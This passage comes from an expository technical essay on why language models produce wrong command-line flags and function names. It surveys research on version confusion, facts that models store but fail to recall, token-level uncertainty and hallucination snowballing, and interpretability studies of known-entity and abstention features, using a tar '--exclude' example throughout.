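Scores on evolving functions fell towards the most recent versions, while scores on stable functions hardly changed. Telling the model which version the code required did not measurably improve its ability to name the function. Giving it a description of the function with the name removed raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take that gain as a sign that models really retrieve knowledge, but some of the improvement may come from the description showing which function the programmer wanted.

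Models rarely gave a function name from the wrong version. For GPT-5.5, such names made up at most 1.1 per cent of answers about evolving functions in any library. Wrong parameters were more common. When GPT-5.5 listed the parameters of PyTorch functions, 6.3 per cent belonged to another version and 6.5 per cent existed in no version studied, though a few of the latter may be valid because some functions accept parameters that their signatures don't list. When the model wrote ordinary code, these rates were only 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, probably because a call needs only some of the parameters and the model can leave out the ones it is less sure of.

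The researchers conclude that models mostly confuse real functions and seldom invent new ones. This is true of GPT-5.5, but their figures show that somewhat older models invented functions more often than they confused real ones in one task. When GPT-5.1 named evolving PyTorch functions from descriptions, 34.2 per cent of its answers had never existed, while 10.0 per cent were real functions but the wrong ones.

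All these figures come from models answering without extended reasoning. With reasoning, three models scored higher on PyTorch, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened at the same rate in newer versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) also cites GitChameleon 2.0, another test of version-specific code, on which leading models succeeded only 48 to 51 per cent of the time.

Command-line tools change in the same way, as tar did when it gave the name `--exclude` to a different option. The training text probably includes both old and new manuals, often with no version number near the option. If flags behave like parameters, telling a model which version of tar is installed may not help much, because the model has learned the options without learning which version each belongs to.

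### Missing or out of reach

The older explanation for errors on rare facts was that models mostly fail to learn them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models did better on questions with more such documents. Larger models learned more rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. The steep fall that Jain and colleagues measured in valid calls to rare cloud functions looks like the same pattern in code.

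In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues designed a test that separates facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

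To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. Both versions resemble the training text that probably contained the fact. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the article. The answer was the bassist for two of them and the band for the other two. Each pair had one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.

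Each model answered every question eight times. The grade g(q) of a question q is the share of its gradable answers that were correct. With E for the two encoding tasks and Q for the four questions, the definitions are:

- encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E
- known: g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

A model encodes a fact if it can produce it in at least one context like those in its training data, and knows the fact only if it can answer questions about it in every wording and in both directions. Thinking, the intermediate text a model can write before its answer, might let it work out a fact it had never stored, so the researchers tested encoding without thinking. They tested knowledge both with and without thinking.

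The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and 11 to 12 per cent with it. Smaller models failed to encode more of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85 per cent with 1 billion weights to 23 per cent with 27 billion, while the share it had encoded but couldn't recall grew.

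The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, would know only 66 per cent of the facts. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. On questions that followed Wikipedia's direction alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, so it could produce about one in six from the article but not from a plain question. A long extract also makes guessing easier, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

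Rare facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded (per cent) | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9 | 83.4 |

The results of Kandpal and colleagues are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues. Kandpal and colleagues measured correct answers, which depend on both storage and recall, in models that stored far less. As models grew, recall became the main difficulty, at least for facts from Wikipedia.

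That restriction matters for flags because Wikipedia is among the most thoroughly covered sources in training data, and developers may give it extra weight. Even a rarely visited article probably has copies and summaries elsewhere, whereas an obscure flag may appear in one manual and a handful of scripts. The figure of 95 to 98 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how many flags a model has stored. Running the same kind of test on manuals would give a better estimate.

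### What brings a stored name back

Models were worse at recalling facts when asked about them in reverse. Calderon and colleagues call a question reverse if it asks for the item that came first in the source text, as when it names Paterson and asks for the band. GPT-5 recalled 74 per cent of encoded facts on reverse questions and 82.9 per cent on direct ones. When the models could choose from four answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognize the connection in both directions but had more trouble producing the answer to a reverse question.

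Users who ask for a flag may often be asking a reverse question. A manual usually names an option and then explains what it does, but users know the purpose and want the name. Popular tools also have tutorials and forum answers that put the purpose first ("to skip a directory, use..."), so a model can learn the connection both ways. An obscure tool may have only its manual. If the results carry over to flags, a model could explain what a rare flag does and still fail to name it when given its purpose.

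Wording mattered much less. Across 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's text and questions in everyday language. This is evidence against rephrasing as a general fix for wrong flags. The comparisons measured overall performance, so rewording may still help with a particular flag, but giving the model more of the original context looks more promising.

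Thinking helped more reliably. In models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. Thinking added 20.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 points on facts from popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

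Thinking helps with such questions even though there is nothing to calculate, which is surprising. The researchers think it more likely that writing about the subject helps the model reach what it has stored than that models deduce the answer from related facts, since these questions need no chain of deductions. A model that first lists tar's other exclusion options might find the right one in the same way. The researchers also rejected the idea that thinking makes answers more varied, and so makes one of eight attempts more likely to be right, because thinking made the answers more consistent. In Python code, however, Fan and colleagues found that extended reasoning raised GPT-5's rate of invented details.

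### Answers that never come out

Some stored answers seem almost impossible to retrieve, even by asking repeatedly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions, which asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it.

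They then measured how well different scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones. For a question q and a scoring method S, the measure is

K(q) = (pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

If a question has two correct and three incorrect candidates, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate, and a method that ranks the correct one higher in five of them gets 0.83. Some methods scored candidates using the model's output, such as the probability of the whole answer or the probability that the model would call the answer true. Another used a simple classifier that the researchers had trained on the model's internal states, using about 2,000 other questions.

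The internal score beat every score based on the output. Its average relative advantage was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced it. An answer with a 0.3 per cent chance per attempt would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95 per cent of the time, so the model must have been very unlikely to produce most of these answers.

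Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12 per cent over the model's single most likely answer. Accuracy could have improved by a further 40 per cent if the correct answers had been among the samples. For flags, this suggests that asking for the same command many times and picking the best version has a limit, because the right option may never appear.

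The classifier's success doesn't prove that the model can use the information. Training on thousands of labelled answers may teach a classifier to combine signals that the model doesn't use when it writes. Calderon and colleagues offer another reading, in which much of this hidden knowledge is ordinary knowledge that the model needs the right context to recall. A model that fails 1,000 times when given only the question might succeed on the first attempt if it saw the beginning of the relevant article.

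### The tip-of-the-tongue comparison

People sometimes know what a thing is but can't produce the word for it. Psychologists call this the tip-of-the-tongue state and study it by reading out a definition and asking for the word. People in this state feel sure they know the word and can often report part of it, such as the first letter. Calderon and colleagues compare this state to a model failing to recall a fact it has encoded, since extra effort often helps in both cases. They also compare models' success on multiple-choice questions to people recognizing answers they couldn't recall.

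Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, looked for something similar inside three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. The test used descriptions of 200 everyday objects that left out the object's name. This is closer to the flag problem than most factual questions are, because the model has to go from what a thing does to what it is called. For each model, there were between 33 and 65 objects that it failed to name but whose names it could match to the right description.

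After reading a description, each model had an internal state that resembled its state for the correct name. Cárdenas Piepereit ranked the correct name against ten control names by this resemblance and averaged 1/rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The averages peaked at 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91 in the three models, compared with 0.27 by chance. Copying the states for a whole description into another prompt made the name much more likely, but this is almost the same as pasting in the description. Copying the state at a single position, halfway through the network, had almost no effect. A third method, which used the model itself to decode the state, stayed close to chance.

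The results for failed names were mixed. In Phi-3, a description and its paraphrase produced states about as similar for objects the model couldn't name as for comparable objects it could. This would fit the model having kept the concept without the name. In SmolLM2, the states were less consistent for objects it couldn't name, but that result did not hold up in every check. Qwen had too few comparable pairs to support a conclusion. In all three models, copying the states raised the name's probability less when the model had failed to produce the name, so information about the name was probably weaker in those cases, though not absent.

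The study gives the analogy only modest support because it used very small models and between 15 and 34 pairs of objects per model. It did not measure anything like the feeling of knowing, or test whether a model that fails to produce a name still has access to part of it. The behaviour also differs, because a person with a word on the tip of the tongue usually notices the gap and stops, while a model can carry on and write a complete, plausible name.

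A model that writes `--exclude-dir` for tar could be partly recalling the correct option, `--exclude`. But a model that had never stored tar's options could write the same flag by combining a common option name with a common ending.

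## How a wrong name is written, token by token

A model can say that it doesn't know a flag, but once it starts writing one, it has to produce every token. At each step some token has the highest probability, even if that probability is low, so the model fills in the part it doesn't remember instead of leaving a blank. Most of the flag's tokens may be easy to predict.

### One doubtful step

Suppose a user asks for a tar command that skips the directory `build`, and the model has written `tar --exclude` so far. The model assigns hypothetical probabilities of 0.55 to `=`, 0.35 to `-dir`, and 0.10 to the rest of its vocabulary combined. Choosing `=` leads to the right command, while `-dir` produces the invented flag `--exclude-dir`. At a temperature of 1, sampling picks `-dir` about one time in three.

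After `-dir`, the rest is routine. The next four tokens might be `=`, `build`, `-` and `cf`, and the model gives each of them 0.97, because that is how the command would continue if tar had the flag. A common way to summarize confidence over several tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

(0.35 × 0.97⁴)^(1/5) ≈ 0.79.

An average probability of 0.79 seems fairly high, but it obscures the one step where the model preferred another token. If ten routine tokens followed `-dir` instead of four, the average would rise to 0.88, although the flag would be no more likely to exist. The lowest probability would still be 0.35. The selective search that Jain and colleagues tested relied on the lowest token probability, so one doubtful token could trigger a search.

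Greedy decoding would choose `=` here and get the command right. But the correct option can continue with different tokens, such as `=` or `='`, which opens a quotation. If the 0.55 were split between these two as 0.30 and 0.25, `-dir` would be the most probable token, and greedy decoding would write the invented flag even though the real one was more likely overall.

The critical token is the one where the invented name diverges from the real one, and in a flag it often comes after the first. Nearly every long option starts with `--`, and the real `--exclude` and the invented `--exclude-dir` also share `exclude`. Some models split `-dir` into a hyphen and `dir`, so after `--exclude-` they could still write a real option such as `--exclude-from`, and the name becomes an invented one only at `dir`. The divergence can even begin before the command. If a model introduces its answer with "tar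 has a special option for directories", plain `--exclude` becomes a less natural continuation.

### Where the wrong candidate comes from

Most of the words in the request favour `-dir`, and only the program's name counts against it. Sun, Gai and colleagues describe a similar case with OLMo-7B in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025). The model was continuing a text about a successful singer born in New York. After the token "El", it wrote "ton John", although Elton John was not born there. "vis Crespo" would have fitted. Adding a sentence about *The Lion King*, for which Elton John wrote songs, made the wrong name even more likely. The two names start with the same token, much as `--exclude=` and `--exclude-dir` start with the same characters.

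The researchers measure how strongly a piece of the input, s, favours a piece of output, o:

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o | s) / P(o)].

The association between a piece of the input, s, and a continuation, o, is positive if the model produces o more often when s is present, and negative if it does so less often. If the pieces of the input act independently, the log-probability of o given the input is log P(o) plus the sum of these associations. The model favors the wrong continuation when its total is higher than the right one's.

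Some more invented numbers show how this could produce the 0.35. Suppose a model puts `-dir` after `--exclude` in 10 per cent of all its commands, in 50 per cent when the request mentions a directory, and in 7 per cent when it mentions tar. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so the probability for a request that mentions both is 0.10 × 5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A model that had learned tar better might write `-dir` in only 1 per cent of tar commands, which would give 0.10 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The calculation assumes that the two mentions act independently, which is doubtful because a model that has learned tar well has also learned what to write when tar and a directory appear together. A model that has learned little about a tool may come closer to the simple sum.

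The better-known tool also has the advantage of appearing in more training examples. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial statements in which a common fact and a rarer one shared most of their tokens, with 2 to 100 times as many examples of the common fact. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gave that answer to the question it belonged to. This ratio rose with the logarithm of the relative frequency, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. It also rose when the distinguishing tokens made up a smaller part of the prompt. For example, in "Write a tar command that skips the directory build", only "tar", one word in nine, distinguishes the request from one about grep.

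The training text in that experiment contained no false statements, so a model can mix up two tools without having read a wrong manual. Larger models showed the effect more strongly, although Jain and colleagues found that larger models called rare functions correctly more often. Both can be true, because the ratio describes competition between two facts, while the share of valid calls also depends on how many functions a model has learned. This explanation is more convincing for an obscure backup program than for tar, whose own `--exclude` is very common. Text about grep, tar and rsync would outweigh the obscure program's manual many times over.

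A wrong candidate can also come from naming conventions alone, because conventions vary. For example, Amazon's command-line tool uses `--dry-run` for its virtual servers and `--dryrun` for its file storage. A model that remembers only that a trial mode exists has to guess the spelling. The irregular Python package names that Churilov mentions pose the same problem, since they may use underscores, dots, hyphens or no separator.

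### Supplying the first token

The most direct evidence that a single token can decide an answer comes from trivia questions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue with greedy decoding. They call this method First-Token Cueing. The title refers to the tip-of-the-tongue state in people, which often ends when they get the first sound of the missing word.

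They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 270 million and 72 billion weights, on about 12,000 questions from three English collections. They left single-token answers out of the main results because the cue would have revealed the whole answer. Another language model graded the responses. In a sample, 93 per cent of its grades matched labels that one of the researchers had checked.

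The cue corrected 21.6 to 48.6 per cent of errors, depending on the model, and at least 40 per cent in all but the three weakest models. Llama-3.1 70B made far fewer errors than the 8B version, but the cue corrected almost the same share of them (46.7 and 46.3 per cent). It also turned about 5 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones in the largest model of each family.

The uncertainty was concentrated at the same place. Its usual measure is entropy,

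H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the model spreads it more widely. In the tar example, using natural logarithms and treating the leftover probability as a single token, the entropy is 0.93 at the choice between `=` and `-dir`, and 0.13 at each of the four routine steps.

Sok and colleagues used the entropy of the first answer token to predict whether the whole answer would be correct. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.83 for Llama-3.1 70B. In a closer look at Llama-3.1 8B, the first token's entropy predicted correctness nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while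 the second and third tokens were much worse predictors.

How much the cue helped depended on how close the model had been to choosing the right token without it. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token | Share of errors (per cent) | Fixed by the cue (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6 | 65.5 |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0 | 50.7 |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4 | 37.5 |
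| Below 1,000 | 13.6 | 30.3 |

In the top row, the model had already chosen the right first token and went wrong later, so supplying that token improved hardly any answers. Even when the right token ranked below 1,000th, supplying it fixed nearly a third of the errors.

All of this concerns short trivia answers, not code. The first token of a person's name narrows the choice a great deal, but the `--` at the start of a flag barely narrows it. An equivalent test for flags would have to supply the first token where the possible flags differ. In the tar example, that would mean giving the model `--exclude=` and checking whether it finishes the command correctly, which it almost certainly would.

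### Whether the cue gives the answer away

The first token is also a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P may guess Paris without having known it. In languages such as Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, supplying it helped less, so some of the benefit probably comes from the information the token carries.

Several controls suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. The researchers also gave two Llama models their own most likely wrong token, which narrows the choice in much the same way as the right one, and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points. Starting the answer with a neutral phrase, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference.

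They then had the same two models answer each question 16 times without a cue, reasoning before each answer. In the 8B model, at least one attempt was correct for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue had fixed, compared with 59 per cent of all errors. In the 70B model, the figures were 62 and 47 per cent. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models store many facts they fail to recall, though with 16 attempts some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

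The strictest test was the crossed-cue control. The researchers took questions for which none of the model's likely first tokens could begin the right answer. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a city, and tested each question with its own first token and with its partner's. For the Olympics question, these cues might be the "P" of Paris and the "L" of London. If the cue works only as a hint, the model should continue from either one with about the same confidence.

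The pairing rules out two other explanations. Some tokens are easy to continue whatever the question, as "Leon" is with "ardo", but they could not favour either side because every token was the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for another. The researchers also compared only pairs in which the model had originally given the two starts probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other.

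Models changed their answers at similar rates whether the cue was the correct start or the wrong one, so a change of answer is weak evidence of what a model has stored. But all four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently, with lower average entropy on 60 to 67 per cent of questions, where chance would give 50. This modest preference disappeared when the wrong start had been far more probable before the cue, but it is hard to explain if the cue is only a hint.

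A model could recognize a correct start without being able to find one. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B begin an answer with the most likely token for each of the 36 letters and digits, complete all 36 answers, and choose the one to which it gave the highest total probability. At least one of the 36 was correct for 64.2 per cent of the questions, but this method chose a correct answer for only 52.2 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for ordinary greedy decoding.

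On questions where greedy decoding began with the wrong character, the model was more confident continuing from the right character than from a typical alternative 83 per cent of the time, but more confident than when continuing from its own wrong start only 40 per cent of the time. Similarly, a model that leans towards `--exclude-dir` might favour `--exclude=` over most other flags but not over `--exclude-dir`. Sok and colleagues expect that choosing between starts will need outside evidence, such as retrieved documents.

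### Answers that begin correctly

Some of the same researchers had earlier examined the probabilities behind wrong answers without changing them. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probability of every first token that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer:

P_mass(c) = Σ P(v), summed over all first tokens v of the answer c.

A wrong answer counts as a commitment failure if this sum was at least 0.2. Across nine Qwen and Llama models trained to follow instructions, commitment failures made up 16 to 47 per cent of wrong answers, and the share grew with model size.

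In about a fifth of these cases, the first token was already wrong. The answer to one question was St Basil's Cathedral, and the model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12. Their total was higher than the 0.31 for "Mos", the start of "Moscow", but greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it chose "Mos". The split between `=` and `='` in the tar example would cause an error in the same way. Such splits were mainly a problem for small models and for base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. In the large instruction-trained models, one form of the right answer usually had nearly all of that answer's probability, but a wrong token had even more.

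The average probability of that wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction training makes models more decisive, whether they are right or wrong. The comparison supports this, but it covers only two model families, and companies change many things at once when they turn a base model into an assistant.

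The other four-fifths of commitment failures began with an acceptable first token and went wrong afterwards. Examples include "Adam Levine" instead of Adam Smith and "George Washington Carver" instead of George Washington. These are the closest parallels to `--exclude-dir`, because the wrong answer begins the same way as the right one.

In the largest instruction-trained models, the second token was almost certain when it still fitted the correct answer, with an entropy of 0.05 to 0.10. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had selected a whole phrase from the first token. But the entropy at the second token of "George Washington Carver" measures only the uncertainty about "Washington", which both names share, and not the uncertainty about "Carver". A model may likewise give `exclude` a probability close to 1 after `--` and then spread the probability over several continuations.

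Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is also less reliable when many names begin the same way. A high probability for "Saint" is weak evidence that a model was close to the right answer, because many other names start with "Saint". The measure would be useless for flags, because almost every correct answer begins with `--`.

Yeom and colleagues found that these later errors made up 12 to 37 per cent of all errors, depending on the model, whereas Sok and colleagues found that the first token was right in only 7.4 per cent of errors. Part of the difference probably comes from the grading. Yeom and colleagues required a response to contain an accepted answer word for word, which would reject some correct answers given in an unexpected form. Such answers often begin with the right token, so they would be counted as later errors. Llama-3.1 8B scored only 33 per cent on their mixture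 of two question collections, while Sok and colleagues measured 77 per cent on one of those collections and 40 per cent on the other. The estimate by Sok and colleagues is probably better for trivia, but command-line flags may go wrong after the first token much more often, because many of them begin the same way.

The critical token is harder to find in longer text. In 500 full-sentence responses from a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, the token with the highest entropy was the start of the answer in only 20 per cent, and within one token of it in 32 per cent. Some of the other peaks are probably harmless choices of wording. The explanation around a command also contains many such choices, so the most uncertain token in a response may not be in the flag.

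### After the wrong token

After the first wrong token, a model's probabilities are much less useful for detecting the error. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses from three Llama-2 models and one Mistral model in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages, typically six to eight tokens long. Entropy distinguished the first token of these passages from ordinary tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For the later tokens, every measure they tried was only slightly better than chance.

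The first-token signal varied a lot between responses, so an average of 0.8 does not make it a reliable warning in each one. The models were also working from supplied documents instead of recalling facts, and none of the text was code. But the pattern matches the tar example, where the model is uncertain at `-dir` and then gives `=build` as high a probability as it would after a real flag.

The model may then defend the mistake. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly before giving an explanation. The explanations contained further false claims, and when the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. So most of the later mistakes came from continuing a text that already contained a wrong answer,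 not from a lack of knowledge. A model that has wrongly written `--exclude-dir` in a tar command may similarly add that "this option tells tar to skip the directory".

Jain and colleagues point out that an invented function call can lead a model to invent the handling of its result. This second error can be harder to notice than the first. The lines after the call may read fields from a response that no real function returns, and they would still be broken after someone corrected the function's name.

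In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how errors accumulate in long factual responses. At the first unsupported claim, the model's entropy jumped, then fell by half within one token. Its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. For those few tokens, the model was confident again while the stronger model still gave its text a low probability.

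An unsupported claim also made the next claim more likely to be unsupported. The risk was 1.08 times as high as after a supported claim in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, and 1.71 times as high in one with 8 billion. The larger model was still less likely to make an unsupported claim in either situation, although Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance that the next was unsupported was 74 per cent in the smallest model and 29 per cent in the 8-billion one. Multiplying by the relative risks gives about 80 and 50 per cent after an unsupported claim.

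Errors may also cluster because some subjects are harder than others. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. He then used the stronger model to steer the weaker one away from tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, which cut unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35 to 74 per cent. This experiment is better evidence of causation than the correlation, although some of the improvement may have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

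The same problem can continue over many turns. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in context. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped, while asking the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the task in the earlier study was to look up numbers and keep a running total, that model size made no difference to the effect, and that letting the models reason before each answer removed it.

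An assistant that runs its own commands has an advantage over a model that only adds numbers, because a wrong flag usually leaves an error message in the conversation alongside the mistake. If the assistant only writes a script for later use, it gets no such message. It may then copy `--exclude-dir` from the first tar command into every other one, because each appearance of the flag in the text makes it more likely to be written again.

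## How a model decides internally whether to answer

A model that is uncertain how tar skips a directory could abstain instead of inventing the option `--exclude-dir`. Researchers have begun to trace what happens inside a network when it answers and when it abstains. A popular explanation of hallucination, which builds on this work, is that recognizing the subject of a question switches off a model's tendency to abstain. The model can recognize the subject without recalling the detail the question asks for, so it sometimes makes the detail up. If this explanation holds for software, a model may invent an option for tar partly because tar is so familiar.

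The evidence comes from questions about athletes, films, authors and similar subjects. Nobody appears to have looked for the same mechanism in questions about flags or functions. Research on invented code, such as that by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, classifies the finished output and does not examine the model's internal states.

### How researchers find features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the internal state that match a recognizable concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the state x as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

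x ≈ b + Σ a_j(x) d_j.

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, a_j(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. In one common version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each state with few features. Other versions cap the number of active features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an autoencoder that describes a state of 2,048 numbers with 50 of its 32,768 features.

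Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "unknown name". The label is an interpretation, and one way to test it is steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's state while it runs (x + αd_j). If the feature marks unfamiliar names, adding it should make the model treat a famous name as unfamiliar.

Attribution graphs show how features affect one another on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced its MLP layers with a substitute made of 30 million features and traced how much each active feature raised or lowered the others. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas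 to Austin.

A graph describes the substitute model, which may differ from the real one, so the researchers checked their findings by changing features in the real model. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

### Features for known and unknown entities

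Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal features that show whether a model can recall facts about the subject of a question. They had Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They discarded the rest, which probably included many partly remembered entities, the cases most similar to a partly remembered tool.

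For each feature, the researchers measured how often it was active at the last token of an entity's name, and subtracted its rate for unknown entities from its rate for known ones. A feature active for 90 per cent of known entities and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature had to work for songs as well as for cities to rank highly. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers.

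The chosen unknown-entity feature responded to "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist, and to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered names are more like invented flags than a made-up person's name is, because each changes one part of a real name.

Next, the researchers steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain almost every time, and it also made the model abstain on a question about a well-known player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, although in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown when steered and declined to answer when not steered. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

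The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, yet those features changed how the chat model behaved. This suggests that chat training used a distinction the base model had already learned.

Steering shows that a feature can change a model's behaviour, but the model may not normally rely on that feature. *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, a 2026 paper, separates these two questions in an audit of the same two Gemma features. The doubt is reasonable because Ferrando and colleagues steered with large pushes, about twice the size of the model's internal state. They also ran a test without any push, in which they altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, and abstention fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model uses that direction, though the change affected every layer and could have had side effects.

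The features also influence recall. Attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the position of the entity's name, and in Gemma these heads attended more to the names of known entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known, while adding the known-entity feature increased it. If the unknown-entity feature activated for a tool the model had learned about, the model might therefore have more trouble retrieving the tool's options. If the known-entity feature activated for an unfamiliar tool, the heads would try to retrieve options the model had never stored.

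Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed its answers only a little. Asking a model whether it knows a tool may therefore reveal less than its internal state does.

### Abstaining by default

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its parts. They began with Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognize. Haiku completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when a user in a conversation asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and replied that it could find no definite record of him.

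The graph for the apology contained two competing pathways. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards the apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" group directly, so this model abstains by default in a conversation. A set of "unknown name" features strengthens this default, and these also seem to be active for any name until something suppresses them.

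In a question about Michael Jordan, his name activates features specific to him, which activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. Those inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features in the real model. When they boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave odd replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

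Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku abstain about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. There is good evidence that familiarity suppresses abstention on these prompts, but they are too few to establish how often this pathway determines whether the model answers.

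The two Batkin replies also suggest that whether a model declines by default depends on the prompt's format. A code editor may send the model an unfinished file instead of a user's question. If the features for conversations are inactive in that case, the "can't answer" features may be too, and the model would fill in a command-line option as readily as it filled in "Pickleball". This is an inference from one example, and companies may train models for code completion differently.

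### The right author and the wrong paper

The case closest to a half-remembered flag is an error Haiku made without any interference. When a user asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When the user asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku said it could not confidently name one.

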